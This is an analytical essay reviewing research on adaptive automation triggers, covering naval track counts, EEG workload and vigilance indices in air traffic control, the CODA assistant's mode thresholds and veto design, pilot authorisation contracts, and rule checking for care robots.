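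In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, de Greef and Arciszewski replaced "workload" with things the system can count, in order to decide when a machine should take over some of this work. In their design, the officer and the computer assess every track at the same time, and their conclusions are stored separately. If the officer has labelled a ship neutral but the computer labels it suspect after a change of course, the system signals the difference. The computer has one of four levels of authority over a track. It can show its assessment on request, point out disagreements, act while alerting the officer, or act without an alert. Adaptive automation then means changing how many tracks the computer handles for each task.

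Some of the counts estimate the demand on the officer. They come from Neerincx's 2003 cognitive task load model, which divides demand into three factors. Other counts show whether the officer is keeping up.

| What the designers want to know | What it means | What the system counts |
|---|---|---|
| Time occupied | The share of the available time that the work fills | All tracks |
| Task-set switches | How often the officer must turn to a different task or object | Different objects and tasks |
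| Level of information processing | How much of the work needs reasoning instead of habit or fixed rules | Unknown, suspect and hostile tracks |
| Gap between the two pictures | How far the officer's assessments have fallen behind | Tracks on which officer and computer differ |
| Reaction time | How quickly the officer deals with new information | Seconds between a signal and the response |

For the first factor, the model uses the well-known planning limit of 70 to 80 percent. Suppose each track needs 20 seconds of attention every ten minutes. Nine tracks would then fill 30 percent of an officer's time, 19 would fill 63 percent, and 34 would need 113 percent. But 19 friendly airliners are easier to handle than 19 unidentified contacts, so the model also includes the other two factors. It places each situation in a three-dimensional space, with overload in the corner where all three factors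 are high and underload in the opposite corner.

De Greef and Arciszewski found the performance counts unreliable as triggers on their own, because signals are infrequent and reaction times vary widely. They expected the combination to work better. A rise in ambiguous tracks would indicate that more work was coming, and a growing gap between the two pictures would then confirm that the officer was falling behind. The track counts could also indicate what kind of help to give, since too many simple tracks pose a different problem from a few puzzling ones.

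The gap is an imperfect measure of performance because the computer may be wrong. An officer who correctly rejects its assessments widens the gap as much as one who has no time to look at them. De Greef and Arciszewski accepted that officer and computer would always disagree to some extent, and treated only an increase in the gap as a warning sign. They didn't specify how large the increase should be, and they left the weight of each type of track as an unspecified constant. Their model therefore provides indicators for an authorisation condition but no invoking threshold.

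### A separate trigger for one missed track

An officer with plenty of spare capacity can still overlook a dangerous track. De Greef and Arciszewski therefore separated "global aiding" from "local aiding". Global aiding relieves an overloaded officer by removing the work that contributes least to the officer's awareness of the situation, while local aiding deals with a specific track that urgently needs attention, however busy the officer is.

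The local trigger is usually a distance from the ship. For example, it can activate when a track is still unidentified at the "identification safety range", when nobody has engaged a hostile missile by a certain distance, or when a target is about to come too close for a weapon to be used. Distance is a proxy for the time left to act. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers eight nautical miles a minute, so a limit of 24 nautical miles would leave three minutes.

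A critical range is much easier to test than a workload threshold. Designers can calculate it from the speed of the threat and the reach of the weapons, without inferring anything about the officer's mind. But they can't tell from the distance why an officer has not acted. De Greef and Arciszewski mention distraction and tunnel vision, but also reluctance to make a decision that could have far-reaching consequences. A computer that acted at the critical range would help a distracted officer but overrule a hesitant one. The same trigger may therefore justify a warning in one case and automatic action in another, just as a car may either warn its driver or brake.

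### When work piles up but ratings stay the same

In de Greef and Arciszewski's first experiment, 18 university students worked at a simplified naval workstation. They had to classify and identify every track within 38 nautical miles and destroy any that dived towards the ship. They rated their workload from one to five every 100 seconds. The three scenarios contained 9, 19 and 34 tracks, of which 1, 7 and 16 respectively showed hostile behaviour.

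The students' average ratings of how busy they felt rose significantly at each step, so the counts predicted those ratings. The averages cover 17 students because a logging failure lost one set of data. But as the number of tracks rose, so did the share that behaved in a hostile way, which went from 11 percent in the easiest scenario to 47 percent in the hardest. The experiment therefore can't show whether volume or difficulty mattered more, which a designer would need to know to weight the counts.

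The second experiment used eight members of the Royal Netherlands Navy, four warfare officers and four assistants, all with several years of operational experience. After a day of instruction and practice, they worked at a prototype workstation with four touch screens, connected to a simulated ship. They built a picture of the surroundings, defended the ship, steered it and directed a helicopter. The four scenarios lasted about 20 minutes each. Two involved conventional air and surface warfare, and the other two involved smuggling, with a possible terrorist attack.

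The trial was originally meant to compare an adaptive version of the system, triggered mainly by performance, with a non-adaptive one. Participants performed clearly better with the adaptive version, but their ratings of workload and trust didn't change. Because the comparison was with no adaptive help, it can't isolate the value of good timing.

De Greef and Arciszewski then used only the non-adaptive runs to examine their indicators. The smuggling scenarios had a larger share of ambiguous tracks, by both the participants' and the computer's assessments. More tracks still needed a first identification, more signals were unanswered, and participants took longer to respond to signals about identity. The extra signals were concentrated in the first three of 16 time slots, when the smuggling scenarios also had more ambiguous tracks. Participants rated their workload every 80 seconds, but their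 ratings weren't significantly higher in the smuggling scenarios. The lack of a difference is more surprising because the analysis counted a missing rating as a five, the highest level.

De Greef and Arciszewski explained this with Veltman and Jansen's 2004 theory of "the adaptive operator". In that theory, as in Robert Hockey's, people meet rising demands by investing more effort or lowering their goals. Those who lower their goals work more slowly, skip less relevant tasks or accept a good result instead of a perfect one. In the naval trial, participants seemed to concentrate on a smaller area around the ship and accept the risk of leaving distant contacts unidentified. One said his workload should have been a five much of the time, because he hadn't got all the work done. De Greef and Arciszewski suggest that lowering goals is a habit from real operations, where a watch lasts eight hours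 and nobody knows how long an effort will have to continue.

The explanation fits the results, but it was proposed after they were known, and the trial didn't test it against alternatives. Some of the backlog could come from the scenario, because an ambiguous track may stay unidentified until more information is available, however hard the officer works. The statistics also look more certain than a sample of eight people can support. Several tests have about 154 degrees of freedom, which suggests that the analysis treated successive readings from the same person as independent.

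If Veltman and Jansen are right, a trigger based on ratings would stay off just when performance was slipping. Automation that waits for a request would also stay off, since officers who have narrowed their task feel comfortable and so have little reason to ask for help. Bodily signals might miss the problem too, because these officers keep their effort steady. Such signals would detect an officer who copes by working harder, but that officer may still be doing everything well. De Greef and Arciszewski concluded that triggers should include at least some measures of performance, not only indicators of workload.

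The theory also affects how researchers should judge the help. People who keep their effort constant may use any relief to resume tasks they had dropped. The help would then increase the amount of work they finish without changing their ratings, which is what the comparison of the two versions found.

Performance measures can also mislead when people are trained differently. Warfare officers left more signals unanswered than their assistants did, mainly in the smuggling scenarios. De Greef and Arciszewski attributed this to training, since assistants learn to build a complete picture, while officers learn to concentrate on contacts that may be dangerous and leave the easy ones to an assistant. In the trial, each person worked alone, so officers had no assistant to handle the easy contacts. A system with the same limit for both ranks would have helped the officers more often, partly because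 they were setting priorities as the navy had taught them.

### An EEG index that changes the controller's display

In air traffic control, researchers have tried to detect effort directly. In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (2016), Aricò, Borghini and colleagues tested 12 students who were finishing three years of controller training at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. The students wore EEG caps while managing traffic on a realistic research simulator, and a high workload reading changed what the radar screen showed.

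The researchers first calibrated the system to each student's brain signals by having the student handle an easy and a hard sample of traffic for three minutes each. The computer cut the EEG into overlapping two-second windows and measured the strength of theta waves at the front of the head and alpha waves further back, in frequency bands adjusted to each student. A classifier then selected the features that best distinguished the two samples and gave each a weight. During the test, it added up the weighted features and averaged the result over 30 seconds. Aricò and colleagues chose that period with controllers and human factors experts, as a compromise between tracking changes in workload and avoiding switching the aids too often.

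They also set a separate threshold for each student. They repeatedly trained the classifier on nine-tenths of the calibration data and tested it on the rest, then chose the threshold that came closest to detecting every window from the hard sample without false alarms from the easy one. The average threshold was 0.48, on a scale where the easy sample lies near 0 and the hard one near 1. The aids turned on above the threshold and off below it, with no hysteresis. If the raw index jumped from 0.2 to 0.9, the 30-second average would take about 12 seconds to cross 0.48.

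The procedure is clear and repeatable, but it sets the threshold roughly halfway between two samples of traffic, not at the point where a student starts making mistakes. A harder calibration sample would have moved the threshold. The method also gives misses and false alarms equal weight, regardless of how much harm each does or how rare overload is.

On average, the classifier was correct for 75 percent of the calibration windows. This figure may be too high, because each window began only an eighth of a second after the previous one and shared almost 94 percent of its data. Unless the researchers kept neighbouring windows together when they divided the data into training and test sets, they tested the classifier on data very similar to what it had learned from. Averaging over 30 seconds should still have made the index steadier in use than the results for individual windows.

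None of the four aids took over a controller's task:

- The screen showed only critical alerts.
- A blue background marked the aircraft whose pilot was speaking on the radio, until the controller moved the mouse over it.
- A shrinking box around the label drew attention to a possible collision, instead of a blinking colour.
- Aircraft that were not in the sector and would not cross it disappeared from the screen.

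Each student completed two comparable 15-minute scenarios, one with the aids available and one without, in random order. Traffic was easy for the first five minutes and hard for the last five. The researchers left the transition out of their comparisons of easy and hard traffic.

| Measure | Result | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of the aids | More in hard traffic than in easy traffic | 0.04 |
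| EEG index in hard traffic | Lower with the aids available | 0.04 |
| EEG index in easy traffic | No difference between scenarios | 0.95 |
| Time taken for actions on the interface | Shorter with the aids available | 0.045 |
| NASA-TLX for the whole scenario | Lower with the aids available, but not significantly | 0.068 |

The EEG index rose significantly from easy to hard traffic without the aids (*p* = 0.03), but not when they were available (*p* = 0.65). The trigger thus tended to fire in the right period, and the students used the interface faster. It is less certain that their workload fell, because the same index controlled the aids and measured the aids' success. Removing aircraft from the screen could also alter brain activity related to vision without relieving the student much. The questionnaire was the only independent measure of workload, and it covered all 15 minutes, so it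 may have diluted an effect limited to the last five.

The evidence is also statistically weak. Aricò and colleagues ran seven tests, each at the 5 percent level. Under the Bonferroni correction, a common way to allow for several tests, each would have needed a *p* value below about 0.007, and none came close. The performance measure combined the times students took for actions such as opening menus and transferring aircraft to the next sector, adjusted for the number of aircraft handled. It didn't include how well the students kept aircraft apart.

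As in the naval trial, the researchers compared the switched aids only with no aids. A student might have done just as well with the blue background and the shrinking box on all the time, which would make the EEG cap unnecessary. Switching makes more sense for the aid that hides aircraft, since a controller with time to spare may benefit from seeing what is happening beyond the sector. The researchers tested all four aids together, so they couldn't identify which ones helped.

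Aricò and colleagues compare their work with a 2014 trial by Abbass and others, in which four air traffic control experts worked on a simulator for 50 minutes. The trial's rules combined an EEG ratio with traffic indicators, much as de Greef and Arciszewski had recommended combining different kinds of evidence. The experts thought they performed better with adaptation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

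### Less automation for an inattentive controller

A controller who only supervises automation may have too little to do. In *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019) address this with a system they designed to give work back to controllers when their vigilance falls. They tested it on 14 professional controllers from Italy's air navigation service, all men, with an average age of 45.

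The simulator represented air traffic control decades from now, with traffic based on real data from Munich airport. About 100 aircraft appeared in each 45-minute scenario. At the high level of automation, the computer accepted arriving aircraft, sent most instructions and resolved predicted conflicts, so the controller mainly watched. At the low level, the controller had to accept aircraft and give speed and altitude instructions by hand. The computer highlighted conflicts predicted within 60 seconds, but the controller had to resolve them. The sector also became larger, and questions about the traffic appeared on the screen.

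The low level also had a trigger based on eye tracking. The system highlighted any aircraft that had flown 1.5 nautical miles, about 22 seconds at 250 knots, without the controller looking at it. Like local aiding on a warship, this trigger concerns one neglected object and requires no judgement about the controller's overall state.

For calibration, each controller supervised highly automated traffic for 15 minutes. The researchers labelled the first five minutes "high vigilance" and the last five "low vigilance", because earlier studies had found that attention declines during monotonous work. They strengthened the contrast by asking questions about the traffic at minutes three and five. The controllers knew there would be two questions but thought they could come at any time, so they could relax after the second. The classifier therefore learned to separate early minutes from late ones.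 Other changes during the 15 minutes, such as in the contact between electrodes and skin, could also have contributed to the difference.

During the test, the computer reviewed the vigilance index every five minutes. It switched to low automation if the readings had been mainly low, and to high automation if they had been mainly high. Each level therefore lasted at least five minutes, which prevents rapid switching. However, a controller whose attention lapsed just after a review would wait nearly five minutes for a response. That delay may be acceptable for boredom, which builds up slowly, but it would be too long for a sudden peak in workload.

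Each controller completed one scenario with automation fixed at the high level and one with the adaptive system, in random order. The average vigilance index was 0.42 with fixed automation and 0.51 with the adaptive system, and the share of time classified as low vigilance fell from 60 to 39 percent. Both differences were significant (*p* values of about 0.002), which is stronger statistical evidence than the Toulouse trial produced. Di Flumeri and colleagues report that eye tracking, performance and questionnaires supported the result.

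The index again both triggered changes in automation and measured their effect. Controllers also used the mouse more and moved their eyes and muscles more under low automation, which can contaminate EEG even after filtering. A more basic limitation is that the comparison condition was uninterrupted high automation. In the laboratory experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, briefly returning a task to operators improved their later monitoring, so a fixed schedule of manual periods might have kept the controllers equally alert without an EEG cap.

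The EEG system in Toulouse added automation when it measured high workload, while the one in the Italian trial removed automation when it measured low vigilance. A tired controller in heavy traffic could produce both readings, so the designers of a system with both rules would have to decide which takes priority. Removing automation is also a poor remedy if low vigilance comes from lack of sleep instead of boredom, because the extra work may be more than the controller can handle.

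### The final trial of CODA

CODA (Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant) was a European research project that ran from September 2023 to February 2026. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which funded it to modernise European air traffic management, describes an assistant that would predict traffic and assess whether controllers could cope with it. The assistant might then raise the level of automation, turn on more tools or ask for a sector to be split. It would act before a reading crossed a limit, which would avoid the delay in the other EEG systems.

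*Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025), a conference presentation of the results, describes a prototype that only selected which flights an AI assistant should manage. It based its choices on current and predicted traffic, tasks and the controller's mental state, including workload, fatigue, stress and vigilance. At low autonomy, the controller had to approve each choice. At high autonomy, the system assigned flights to the AI without approval, and the controller could take them back.

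Four controllers tested CODA's system in Madrid in March 2025. CODA's *Description of the final validation platform* (2025) identifies the simulator as ESCAPE Light. People playing pilots spoke to the controllers, and yellow circles marked the aircraft the AI was managing. Traffic rose steadily in one scenario, fell in another, and had two sharp peaks in the third.

Bonelli reports better vigilance and situation awareness, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts between aircraft at peak traffic. Mental workload didn't change significantly, which Bonelli attributes to the time needed to learn the system and the need to monitor the aircraft that the AI was managing. This need for monitoring is a problem for any design that hands over flights, because the controller has to check on an aircraft instead of directing it. The naval results suggest another possible explanation, that controllers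 used the relief to do other tasks more thoroughly.

A non-significant result from four people means very little. With one comparison per person, the signed-rank test that Di Flumeri and colleagues used can't produce a *p* value below 0.125, even if all four improve. Bonelli gives no effect sizes, so the reported gains in vigilance, stress and fatigue are just as hard to judge.

The project's accounts of workload also differ. CODA (2025) listed workload among the improvements when it announced its final results in July. That announcement covered a concept workshop and a smaller simulation as well as the Madrid trial, so the improvement may have come from an earlier exercise or a different measure. Bonelli's finding of no significant change is more specific to the Madrid trial.

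According to Bonelli, CODA's predictions of workload and fatigue matched expectations reasonably well, but those of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed little over time. A prediction that barely changes can't support a useful threshold, so it was still hard to act on stress in advance. Bonelli rates EEG as reliable for measuring all four states in real time. CODA's *Our Third Newsletter is Out*, written while the team was choosing its EEG headset and skin-conductance sensor, was more cautious, noting that unreliable data and discomfort persisted even with newer sensors.

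The Madrid trial found no measurable effect on the number of aircraft passing through the sector or on cost efficiency. Bonelli nevertheless thinks the system is likely to increase capacity. If managers used it to do so, they would be adding traffic based on a trial that didn't show a reduction in workload. CODA places the system at the second of nine levels of technology readiness, where developers are still working out the concept.

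### Sample size, calibration and realism

These trials compared people with themselves, which makes a small sample more informative because differences between individuals matter less. Even so, a trial with 12 people has an 80 percent chance of detecting a benefit only if the average benefit is at least about 0.9 times the standard deviation of participants' individual changes, or about 0.8 times with 14 people. Small trials that find a significant benefit also tend to overestimate it, because only a large estimate reaches statistical significance. The three EEG trials in Toulouse, Italy and Madrid involved overlapping teams, including the company BrainSigns, so they are not fully independent confirmations of the method.

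The EEG system in Toulouse needed six minutes of calibration traffic for each person, and the one in Italy needed 15. Individual calibration avoids a common threshold, which is unreliable because people differ so much. But both systems were tested on the same day they were calibrated, so the trials don't show whether a controller could use the same settings on the next shift. If not, every controller might need a calibration session before each shift, including a busy period to define "high" or a dull one to define "low". Counts of tracks and signals need no sensors or individual calibration, although the difference between officers and assistants shows that they may need a separate limit for each role.

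Clean EEG recordings are harder to get during realistic work than in laboratory tasks. The students in Toulouse spoke and moved as controllers normally do, which disturbs the recordings, and the software discarded any window that appeared contaminated. Controllers talk and move more in heavy traffic, so the system may have had the least usable data when a reading mattered most. Aricò and colleagues don't report how many windows they lost.

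The naval trial had experienced crew and missions written with navy experts, but it separated officers from the assistants who normally share their work. The Italian controllers knew their profession well but were supervising automation that doesn't exist yet. The traffic in Toulouse was realistic, but the researchers scheduled five minutes of high demand in every 15. No participant in these trials worked a full shift under an automatic trigger, so nobody yet knows how often one would fire during ordinary work or how long controllers would tolerate it.

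## Writing the rule with the people who will work under it

Controllers are unlikely to keep using a system that takes over tasks at moments they can't predict, even if it did well in a trial. The CODA team therefore consulted controllers while designing its assistant. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting policy. The policy specifies which tasks the assistant may take, which readings it uses, how it moves between modes and how a controller can stop it, but leaves the numerical limits open.

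### Which tasks the assistant may take

CODA is meant for en-route control, which handles aircraft between airports. Preventing collisions always stays with the controller, but the assistant may handle parts of the work of keeping traffic orderly. A task is eligible only if it passes five tests:

1. It doesn't create, change or replace an instruction that keeps aircraft apart or is otherwise critical to safety.
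2. It has no direct and immediate effect on the minimum distances between aircraft.
3. Its duration and consequences are limited.
4. The controller can see it, interrupt it, reverse it and recover from it.
5. Nothing in the current traffic, coordination or radio communication makes it unclear whether the assistant should have the task.

Whether automation may take an action can depend on the situation. Automation may be allowed to adjust an aircraft's speed to smooth the flow of traffic, but never to keep two aircraft apart. CODA also leaves every flight in a suspected conflict to the controller.

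Here, "taking over" a task means only that the task moves to the assistant's side of the screen, with a notice, a reason and a way to take it back. It does not authorize the assistant to issue instructions that separate aircraft.

The fifth test is the hardest to automate. A controller may be delaying a routine instruction on purpose, to keep several landing sequences possible, and the software may have no information about that plan. Veyrié and colleagues accept that designers still have to turn these categories into testable criteria.

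### Modes, scores and waiting times

CODA has three modes. The team thought more modes would confuse controllers, while an on-off choice couldn't distinguish recommending a task from taking it.

| Mode | What CODA does | What the controller can do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors and informs | Assigns every task |
| Proactive-Light | Recommends taking a task | Approves or rejects it |
| Proactive-Strong | Starts taking a task and gives notice | Vetoes it or takes it back |

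Three indices determine the mode. The traffic index reflects the number of aircraft and how complicated their paths are. The task-load index reflects pending routine tasks and the controller's logged actions. The mental-state index comes from bodily and behavioural signals of workload, stress, fatigue, vigilance and drowsiness. A high mental-state value means the controller needs more support.

CODA rates each index as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), once for the present and once for the near future. It then calculates a score for each index:

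*score* = *w*<sub>now</sub> × *current level* + *w*<sub>soon</sub> × *predicted level*

The two weights add up to 1. The highest of the three scores, *S*, drives the changes of mode:

- **Manual to Light:** *S* stays at or above the upper Light threshold for a set time.
- **Light to Strong:** *S* stays at or above the upper Strong threshold for a set time, and CODA has a mental-state reading with enough confidence.
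- **Strong to Light:** *S* stays at or below the lower Strong threshold for a set time, or the mental-state reading becomes missing or doubtful.
- **Light to Manual:** *S* stays at or below the lower Light threshold for a set time, or the mental-state reading becomes missing or doubtful.

The separate upper and lower thresholds provide hysteresis. The waiting time for reducing help is at least as long as the one for adding it, so a brief lull doesn't end the help. The policy doesn't give values for the weights, thresholds, waiting times or minimum confidence.

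### One busy spell with invented numbers

Suppose the current level has a weight of 0.6 and the predicted level 0.4. Light turns on at a score of 2.0 and off at 1.5, while Strong turns on at 2.5 and off at 2.0. CODA waits 30 seconds before adding help and two minutes before reducing it. These values and the readings below are invented. Each cell shows the current level, the predicted level and the score.

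| Time | Traffic | Task load | Mental state | *S* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 1, 2: 1.4 | 1, 1: 1.0 | 1, 1: 1.0 | 1.4 | Manual |
| 10:04 | 2, 3: 2.4 | 2, 2: 2.0 | 1, 2: 1.4 | 2.4 | Light from 10:04:30 |
| 10:08 | 3, 3: 3.0 | 2, 3: 2.4 | 2, 2: 2.0 | 3.0 | Strong from 10:08:30 |
| 10:11 | 3, 3: 3.0 | 2, 3: 2.4 | Doubtful | 3.0 | Strong ends at once |
| 10:15 | 2, 1: 1.6 | 1, 2: 1.4 | 2, 1: 1.6 | 1.6 | Light continues |
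| 10:18 | 1, 1: 1.0 | 1, 1: 1.0 | 1, 1: 1.0 | 1.0 | Manual from 10:20 |

At 10:15, the score of 1.6 is too low to switch Light on but too high to switch it off, so the help continues.

The table assumes that CODA stays in Light after losing the mental-state reading at 10:11. Veyrié and colleagues write that an unreliable reading limits CODA to Light or keeps it in Manual, depending on the safety policy. But their list of transitions also moves CODA from Light to Manual when the reading is lost. Applied literally, that transition would remove all help at peak traffic because a sensor had slipped. Traffic alone could then switch Light back on 30 seconds later. If the missing reading still counted as a reason to leave Light, CODA would keep switching between the two modes, which the waiting times are meant to prevent.

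The weights determine whether CODA can act on a forecast alone. If traffic is low now but the forecast is high, the score is 1.8, so Light stays off. With equal weights, the score would be 2.0 and Light would switch on. Small changes to a threshold may have no effect. With the weights in the example, each score can take only nine values, and none lies between 2.4 and 2.6, so a Strong threshold of 2.5 has the same effect as one of 2.6.

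### Whether mental state alone can raise automation

According to Veyrié and colleagues, a high mental-state index can support more automation when traffic or task load also indicates demand, but their formula doesn't include that condition. It uses the highest of the three scores. If traffic and task load are low but mental state is high, both now and in the forecast, the scores are 1, 1 and 3, so CODA would move to Light and then, if the reading was reliable, to Strong.

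Three indices with three levels each, at two points in time, give 3<sup>6</sup> = 729 combinations. With the invented numbers, mental state alone would switch on Light in 80 of them. In 32 of those 80, it could also raise CODA to Strong. The five tests would still stop the assistant from taking critical tasks, but a drowsy or bored controller in a quiet sector might lose the few tasks that were keeping them alert. The Italian trial described earlier instead gave work back when vigilance fell.

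One fix would be to calculate *S* from traffic and task load only. If that demand triggered Light, the rule could then use mental state to determine whether Strong was justified.

In *Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)*, an earlier paper from the project, Marsman, Lingam and colleagues consulted three former controllers, who said that some stress makes controllers more efficient. One of the paper's 14 design strategies is therefore to consider how effective the controller's actions are and to distinguish effective from ineffective stress. But the published formula contains no measure of effectiveness, so unless the software that estimates mental state distinguishes the two, a controller working well under pressure would get the same score as one who was struggling.

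### From 729 combinations to a short decision tree

Nobody could learn or review 729 rules, so the CODA team used a decision tree, a series of questions leading to one of three actions: increase automation, decrease it or leave it unchanged. A program built the tree from the six current and predicted levels. The team limited it to four questions per path, so it has at most 16 endpoints. Designers can read each path as a short rule, such as increasing automation when traffic is high or about to become high, and block any that seem unsafe.

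The limit also means that each decision uses at most four of the six readings, so the tree could leave out a forecast or mental-state reading that would have changed a controller's mind.

Accounts of the tree's role differ. Veyrié and colleagues present the thresholds as the rule that runs during operation, and the tree as a tool for engineering and audit. *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025), a review that includes CODA, describes the tree as choosing the mode. If the thresholds choose the mode but the tree supplies the explanation shown to controllers, a controller might read a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the change.

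To compare the policy with people's expectations, the team sent out short online questionnaires. Each question described a combination of traffic, task load and mental state, and respondents judged whether automation should increase, decrease or stay the same. Project partners, engineering students, student controllers and expert controllers supplied 215 judgements. Even if each judgement concerned a different combination, they would cover less than 30 percent of the 729 combinations. Some came from the organisations developing the system. Veyrié and colleagues use the judgements to adjust thresholds and find mismatches, and don't treat them as proof that controllers would accept the policy.

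### What controllers asked for

The stronger evidence on acceptance comes from three workshops in Toulouse with eight controllers, all instructors with more than 15 years of experience.

| Workshop | Participants besides the researchers | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Four expert controllers, three student controllers | Where help might be useful and where it would be unsafe |
| July 2024 | Two expert controllers, two engineering students | Early screens and the three modes |
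| October 2024 | Two expert controllers | The final prototype |

At the first workshop, the researchers asked about routine work and its difficulties before mentioning automation. They then asked which tasks should always stay with the controller. This order made it easier for participants to reject automation altogether.

The clearest disagreement was over the veto. The prototype gave controllers 5 seconds to object in Strong mode. At the last workshop, they called this much too short and said 10 seconds would be better and 15 better still. They also wanted to be able to take a task back until the assistant had started it. In response, the team specified a longer, adjustable veto period and a "commit point" after which the controller must correct the action through normal procedures.

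A longer veto period also delays the help. With the 30-second wait in the example and a 15-second veto period, Strong mode would take its first task 45 seconds after demand crossed the threshold. The controllers gave their opinion on a prototype, and nobody measured how long they need to notice and judge a proposed takeover in heavy traffic.

Controllers also wanted advance warning of mode changes. They plan about five or six minutes ahead and said that having only three minutes became uncomfortable. A traffic forecast can give that much warning, but a sudden jump in the current mental-state reading can't. Designers may have to choose between warning controllers early and reacting quickly to changes in their mental state.

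The controllers wanted very little information about mental state. A single word such as "FATIGUE" would be enough, with details available on request. They asked for CODA's actions to appear on the radar screen with a distinguishing symbol, and for an alert to the supervisor when a controller was overloaded or fatigued. They also didn't want to lose time checking the assistant's work, and recommended using the assistant in moderation to keep their skills.

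When asked to sort tasks by importance, they grouped them as critical, non-critical or uncertain. But a fixed list won't work because the importance of some tasks depends on the situation. Managing aircraft in a holding pattern, for example, becomes more critical as the number of aircraft grows.

These workshops show what a few experts would accept, but not whether the policy reduces workload or prevents errors. Veyrié and colleagues make no claim about those effects, and the four-controller trial in Madrid was meant to examine them. The participants may also have been unusually open to new technology. Only two people at one school commented on the veto, although the team reasonably acted on single comments when they exposed a possible safety problem.

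Causse and colleagues describe AdaptiveCoPilot, a cockpit system that changes how it presents guidance according to a measure of blood oxygen in the brain. Three expert pilots helped set its rules. Eight licensed pilots then tried it in a virtual-reality cockpit, along with an unadapted version and one that changed at random. With the adaptive version, they finished tasks faster and spent more time in what the researchers considered the best mental states. The comparison with the random version helps test whether the timing of the changes mattered, although eight pilots is a small group.

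### Contracts made before take-off

In CODA, controllers approve or veto help while they work, whereas pilots in the British Ministry of Defence's Cognitive Cockpit project authorised it before take-off. *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, a 2002 conference paper by Taylor, Brown and Dickson, traces the project to earlier proposals for a "safety net" in fighter aircraft. The system would temporarily take control from a pilot who had blacked out under high acceleration or no longer knew which way was up. Pilots were cautious about the idea and worried about its reliability. Overriding the pilot's authority "proved hard to sell", even though the system was meant for emergencies in which the pilot might be unable to fly.

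The project's answer was PACT, short for pilot authorisation and control of tasks. It has six levels:

| Level | Name | What the computer may do | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commanded | Nothing | Performs the task |
| 1 | At Call | Advise when asked | Asks for advice if needed |
| 2 | Advisory | Advise | Decides whether to accept |
| 3 | In Support | Advise, and act if authorised | Authorises the action |
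| 4 | Direct Support | Act unless the pilot objects | Can revoke the action |
| 5 | Automatic | Act by itself | Can interrupt |

During mission planning, the pilot assigns each task a usual level and agrees when the computer may change it. The project calls these agreements contracts. One covers the release of chaff, material that confuses enemy radar. The usual level is 5, but in some circumstances, such as when less than 30 percent of the chaff is left, it may fall, though only to 4, 2 or 0. That condition is easy to check because it depends on the remaining supply, not on the pilot's state of mind.

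Taylor and colleagues also describe a scenario in which inferred stress contributes to a change in automation levels. After a missile attack, the aircraft is leaking fuel. The pilot stares at the map, doesn't act on advice and loses altitude, while the monitoring system detects signs of stress. The computer raises the flight-control system from level 1 to 2 and ground-collision avoidance from 2 to 3. It raises flares and electronic countermeasures from 3 to 4, but lowers missile-avoidance manoeuvres from 3 to 2 because fuel is short. When the pilot asks why, the display shows reduced pilot capacity as the reason.

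In PACT, each task has its own contract, so the same event can increase automation for one task and reduce it for another. CODA has one mode at a time, although controllers can still accept or reject individual tasks. PACT's flexibility means that a busy pilot must remember the current automation level of several systems.

At level 4, a conscious pilot can veto the computer's action, but an unconscious one can't, so level 4 then works like level 5. The pilot authorises the computer to act by agreeing before the flight, not by staying silent in the air. This partly answers pilots' objection to being overridden, but only for situations they foresaw and the computer recognises correctly.

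The scenario is a design illustration, and Taylor and colleagues give no threshold for how strong signs of stress must be to count. They based it on an earlier scenario that a test pilot flew repeatedly, but they added the disorientation episode for a written walkthrough, so the episode doesn't show that the monitoring system could recognise a disoriented pilot.

### Rules with exceptions

When a system has many rules with exceptions, the rules can contradict one another in ways that are hard to spot. Researchers working on care robots have developed a notation for such rules, which they call SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules, and software that checks them. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that these rules govern how a system responds to particular circumstances and don't set its overall goals.

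Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a process that begins by listing what the system can detect and do. Ethicists, lawyers, engineers, users and others then turn broad principles into rules, and software checks the rules before anyone builds them into the system. Each rule names an event and a response, often with a deadline, and may add exceptions introduced by "unless". Three rules for a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments read roughly as follows:

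- When it is mealtime, inform the user within 10 minutes, unless the user is occupied, in which case remind them later.
- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When the user is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the user doesn't assent, in which case don't call for four minutes.

The notation can also represent a state such as distress by degree. Suppose an undressed user asks a robot to open the curtains. A rule could protect the user's privacy by having the robot refuse unless "user distressed" is above medium. As with CODA's mental-state index, someone still has to define which voice, movement or bodily reading counts as medium.

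Sharp boundaries between grades are also a problem, because a tiny change in a reading can reverse the response. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. For example, a user might be distressed to degree 0.6, and the robot could weigh that against how much opening the curtains would invade their privacy. This avoids abrupt boundaries in the description, but the robot must still either open the curtains or leave them closed, and its designers have to justify the degrees and the way it combines them.

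The automated checks look for pairs of rules that no system could always obey together, and for redundant rules, which are always satisfied by obeying another rule. They also use a second method, which examines all the rules together to find harmful behaviour that they fail to prevent and useful behaviour that they wrongly forbid.

The care robot's second and third rules conflict. If the user falls at noon and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds 30 seconds later, the robot must call emergency support by 12:02:30 but may not call until 12:04. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calling to one minute, which would leave time to call before the deadline.

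The third rule also treats silence as refusal. Under the rule as written, the robot would delay its call if the user was unconscious and couldn't assent. In CODA's Strong mode, silence counts as consent, so the assistant proceeds unless the controller objects. Anyone who writes a consent rule has to decide what a missing answer means, and the safe choice depends on whether acting or waiting does more harm.

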